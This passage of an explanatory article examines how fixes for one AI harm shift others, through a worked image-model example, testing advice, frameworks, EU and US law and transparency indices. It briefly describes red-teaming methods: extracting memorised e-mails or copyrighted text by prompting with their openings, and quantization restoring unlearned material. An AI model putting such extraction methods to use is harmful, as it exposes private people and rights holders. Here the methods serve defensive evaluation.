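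| Licensed data, 8-bit | 10 | 80 | 30 | 6.8 |
| Licensed data, 4-bit | 16 | 70 | 20 | 5.9 |

The electricity figures include training, which takes 200 megawatt-hours for each model. The company expects customers to keep 100 million pictures, so training adds 2 watt-hours to each picture kept. With the narrow filter and eight bits, making a picture takes 2 watt-hours and customers keep one in two, so each picture kept takes 4 watt-hours to make, or 6 with training included.

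The licensed version produces more recognizable people because its dataset is smaller. Training repeats each photograph more often, so the model memorizes more faces. It also copies photographs, but the licences cover most of those copies.

The company can first discard any version that another version beats on every measure. The narrow filter does better than the strict filter in all four columns at both eight bits and four bits, so the company can discard both strict versions. The difference between the eight-bit counts of 60 and 50 recognizable people could be due to chance, but nothing in the table favours the strict filter.

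The company next checks the results against the legal minimums. The law seldom sets a number for this kind of harm, so lawyers have to judge what the results mean. Suppose they conclude that a quality gap of more than 12 points would probably be unlawful discrimination in one of the company's markets. That rules out the four-bit licensed version. If the company had tested the licensed model only at eight bits, it would have seen a gap of 10 points and missed the problem.

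The table leaves out some legal conditions. If the web images came from sites that had opted out, and the law required the company to respect those opt-outs, good scores would not make the narrow filter lawful. The company would then have to reconsider any version it had rejected only because the narrow filter was better. The strict versions would still fail, because their quality gaps of 14 and 17 points exceed the 12-point limit.

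Three versions remain: the narrow filter at either precision, and licensed data at eight bits. We can't calculate which is best, but arithmetic can make the disagreement clearer. Per 100,000 test prompts, licensed data avoids 190 unlicensed copies compared with the four-bit narrow filter, but exposes 40 more recognizable private people. Leaving aside the small difference in bias and the extra electricity, someone who prefers licensed data to that filter must think that avoiding 4.75 unlicensed copies (190 / 40) is worth exposing one more person.

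People can then argue about that number, and the company should consult photographers and people who might appear in the pictures before it decides. It should publish the table, its decision and its reasons, including what would change the decision. It should also look for options that might reduce the conflict, such as removing recognizable faces from the licensed photographs or paying people for portraits they consent to.

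The comparison also has an environmental impact. Training all three models takes 600 megawatt-hours, of which 400 go into models that the company never releases. That adds an average of 4 watt-hours to each picture customers keep. If small trial models took a twentieth of the energy, the company could compare the three options using 30 megawatt-hours, then train only the chosen model at full size. It would still need to test the full-size model, since the side effects might differ from those of the trial version.

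### What to test first

Developers cannot test everything, so they should start with the harms that depend on what a mitigation changes, since those are the most likely to be affected. After filtering data, a developer should measure which groups lost the most examples and whether the model has memorized more of the remaining data. After fine-tuning a model for privacy, the most urgent tests are for unequal treatment and wrongful refusals. A new guardrail adds computing to every answer, so the developer should measure its electricity use as well as whom it blocks. The remaining harms still need at least a quick test, because some side effects are unexpected.

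The final tests should use exactly what people will receive, including the compressed weights, guardrails and hidden instructions. This is especially important after unlearning, because four-bit quantization can bring back the removed material. Developers who release open weights should also test the compressed versions that users are likely to make.

Direct questions are easy to ask, but they mostly measure whether a model refuses. In CrossRiskEval, one model refused every direct request for personal information, yet a stronger attack extracted more e-mail addresses from it than before the fix. Developers should therefore also try to extract memorized material, for example by giving a model the start of a private message or a copyrighted story.

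Testing at only one strength can also mislead. In the experiment with planted nonsense words, differential privacy worked against a small number of planted sentences but not against thousands. Waheed and colleagues warn that testing at either strength alone would have led to a wrong judgment of the defense.

Developers should report results separately for each group, as *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* recommends, and include the worst result as well as the average. But the number of groups grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations. Developers can start with groups the mitigation is likely to affect and ask members of those groups what the tests have missed.

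Each group also needs enough test cases. Suppose a fix raises the share of bad pictures from p₁ = 2% to p₂ = 4% for one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 1,140

pictures from the original model and as many from the altered one. If the developer tests 20 groups and nothing has changed, about one will still appear to have changed by chance. It makes sense to test any group that shows a change again, with new prompts, before altering the model.

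Harms that are hard to reverse deserve early attention, even if they seem less likely. A developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, but can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Checking consent, licences and opt-outs before training is much easier than removing the material afterwards. If developers keep a secure copy of lawfully collected data that a filter removed, they can undo a bad filter, but the copy creates its own privacy risk and needs a deletion date.

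### What existing tools leave out

Several published tools cover parts of this process. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, trace unfair results to six sources along the life cycle:

- **Historical bias:** the data accurately reflects an unjust world.
- **Representation bias:** some groups have too few examples.
- **Measurement bias:** the data records a poor substitute for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes.
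- **Aggregation bias:** one model treats different groups as if they were the same.
- **Evaluation bias:** the test data or the measure of success suits some groups better than others.
- **Deployment bias:** people use the system in a way its makers did not intend.

Finding the source of a bias can prevent a useless fix. In one of the framework's examples, an engineer improves a smile detector for women by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague collects more data on women for a system that rates job applicants, but it still marks women down because the human ratings it learns from are unfair. The colleague has gathered more personal data without making the system fairer. The framework helps to find the cause of a bias but doesn't measure effects on privacy, copyright or energy use. A later version added a seventh source, learning bias, which covers modelling choices that widen the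 gaps between groups. These can include training methods that protect privacy and compressing the model.

The broader framework by Solaiman and colleagues lists seven things to evaluate in a model before its uses are known, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and environmental costs. It puts copyright, along with jobs, under a separate heading about effects on society. The framework also recommends testing for unequal performance again after adding safety measures, which would catch some of the conflicts that filters cause. But it mostly collects existing tests for one harm at a time and does not explain how to choose when their results conflict.

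Amulet, a software library that Waheed and colleagues built, comes closest to testing for conflicts directly. They reviewed 11 earlier libraries and found none that could measure how a defense against one risk affects another. Amulet covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, but not copyright or energy use. It also can't yet combine two defenses that act during training, such as differential privacy and training on distorted inputs, so a developer who needs both has to build that test separately.

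*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* is more useful for organizing the work. Smith and colleagues provide a checklist for each of their six stages and suggest assigning particular people to examine decisions throughout the project. They ask teams to write down why they made each choice and what they gave up. They deliberately don't say which choice is better, because people hold different values. Their list of harms has no entry for copyright. Their main discussion of environmental impact is in the chapter on training, although a popular model may use more energy after its release than during training.

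Environmental tools have the opposite gap. Bahi and colleagues map five environmental impacts across seven phases, from making hardware to disposing of it, with a separate phase for AI agents. They also propose nine indicators for assessing a system. But a system could score well on all these measures and still treat minorities badly or reproduce copyrighted novels.

A developer could use Suresh and Guttag's framework to find the cause of a bias, Amulet to test a proposed fix, and an environmental assessment to measure the fix's energy use. Copyright would need a separate test, because none of these tools covers it fully.

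### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this testing, but part of the Act doesn't apply yet. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias and arrange human oversight. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how their measures for meeting these requirements may interact, which comes close to a duty to look for conflicts. The article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not cover carbon emissions.

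These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*) and to August 2028 for most AI that is part of a regulated product. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since August 2, 2026.

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave the EU more time. Developers could use the delay to build joint tests, but the new dates don't require them to.

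Most chatbots and image generators are not high-risk systems. The models behind them usually come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Their providers must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs. They must also document the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but need only give this to regulators on request. Providers of the most capable models must also test for "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. The GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

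A company could follow all the rules for general-purpose models without checking whether its copyright policy had made the model worse for speakers of a small language. The rules require it to document the training content and energy use, but not to compare versions of the model.

American rules are patchier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. Neither law requires a bias test or an energy figure. NIST's federal framework recommends looking at trade-offs, but it is voluntary.

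### What companies disclose

Outsiders can't check for shifted harms if developers don't disclose what they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall in scores exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers made the index harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. All 14 companies in the index prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers had to search for public information about the other six. Four companies were new to the index in 2025, and all four scored in the bottom half.

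Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but gave no such figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Meta's score on the index fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a commercial developer can be transparent.

Companies disclose least about the data, computing and other resources used to build their models, which is the information a test for shifted harms needs most. On the indicators for these resources, they averaged 9.2 points out of 34. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that 10 of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information, and that only IBM gave enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped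 with the tests it used. Without that information, a good score on a bias test could mean that the answers were in the model's training data.

The index now includes a question about how companies' mitigations correspond to the risks they have identified. Also asking which other risks they measured before and after each mitigation would add little to a company's report and give readers much more information about conflicts between risks.

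### The cost of testing and the split between regulators

Joint testing takes money as well as electricity. In the worked example, testing six candidates and the unfiltered original on 20 groups would require 1,140 × 20 × 7, or about 160,000 pictures. Checking them at ten seconds each would take one person about 443 hours and, at €30 an hour, cost about €13,300. By comparison, the European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, as reported in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

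A large company can afford this, but a university or a small firm may not be able to. Programs can check most pictures much more cheaply, while people review a sample from every group to catch the programs' mistakes. Shared public tests would also help, although developers may train models to do well on them. An independent body could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

Even thorough test results may reach the wrong people, because oversight is divided among several bodies. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Data-protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and courts decide copyright disputes. In the United States, California's attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law, while copyright cases go to federal courts.

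A data-protection authority that orders stronger privacy protections in a model's training may never learn that the model has become less accurate for a minority. An equality body may find out only when people complain.

Regulators could avoid much of this without merging. An authority that orders a change could require the company to repeat its tests for all four harms and send the results to every regulator concerned. The regulators would need legal permission to share confidential documents, and someone would have to resolve any incompatible demands.
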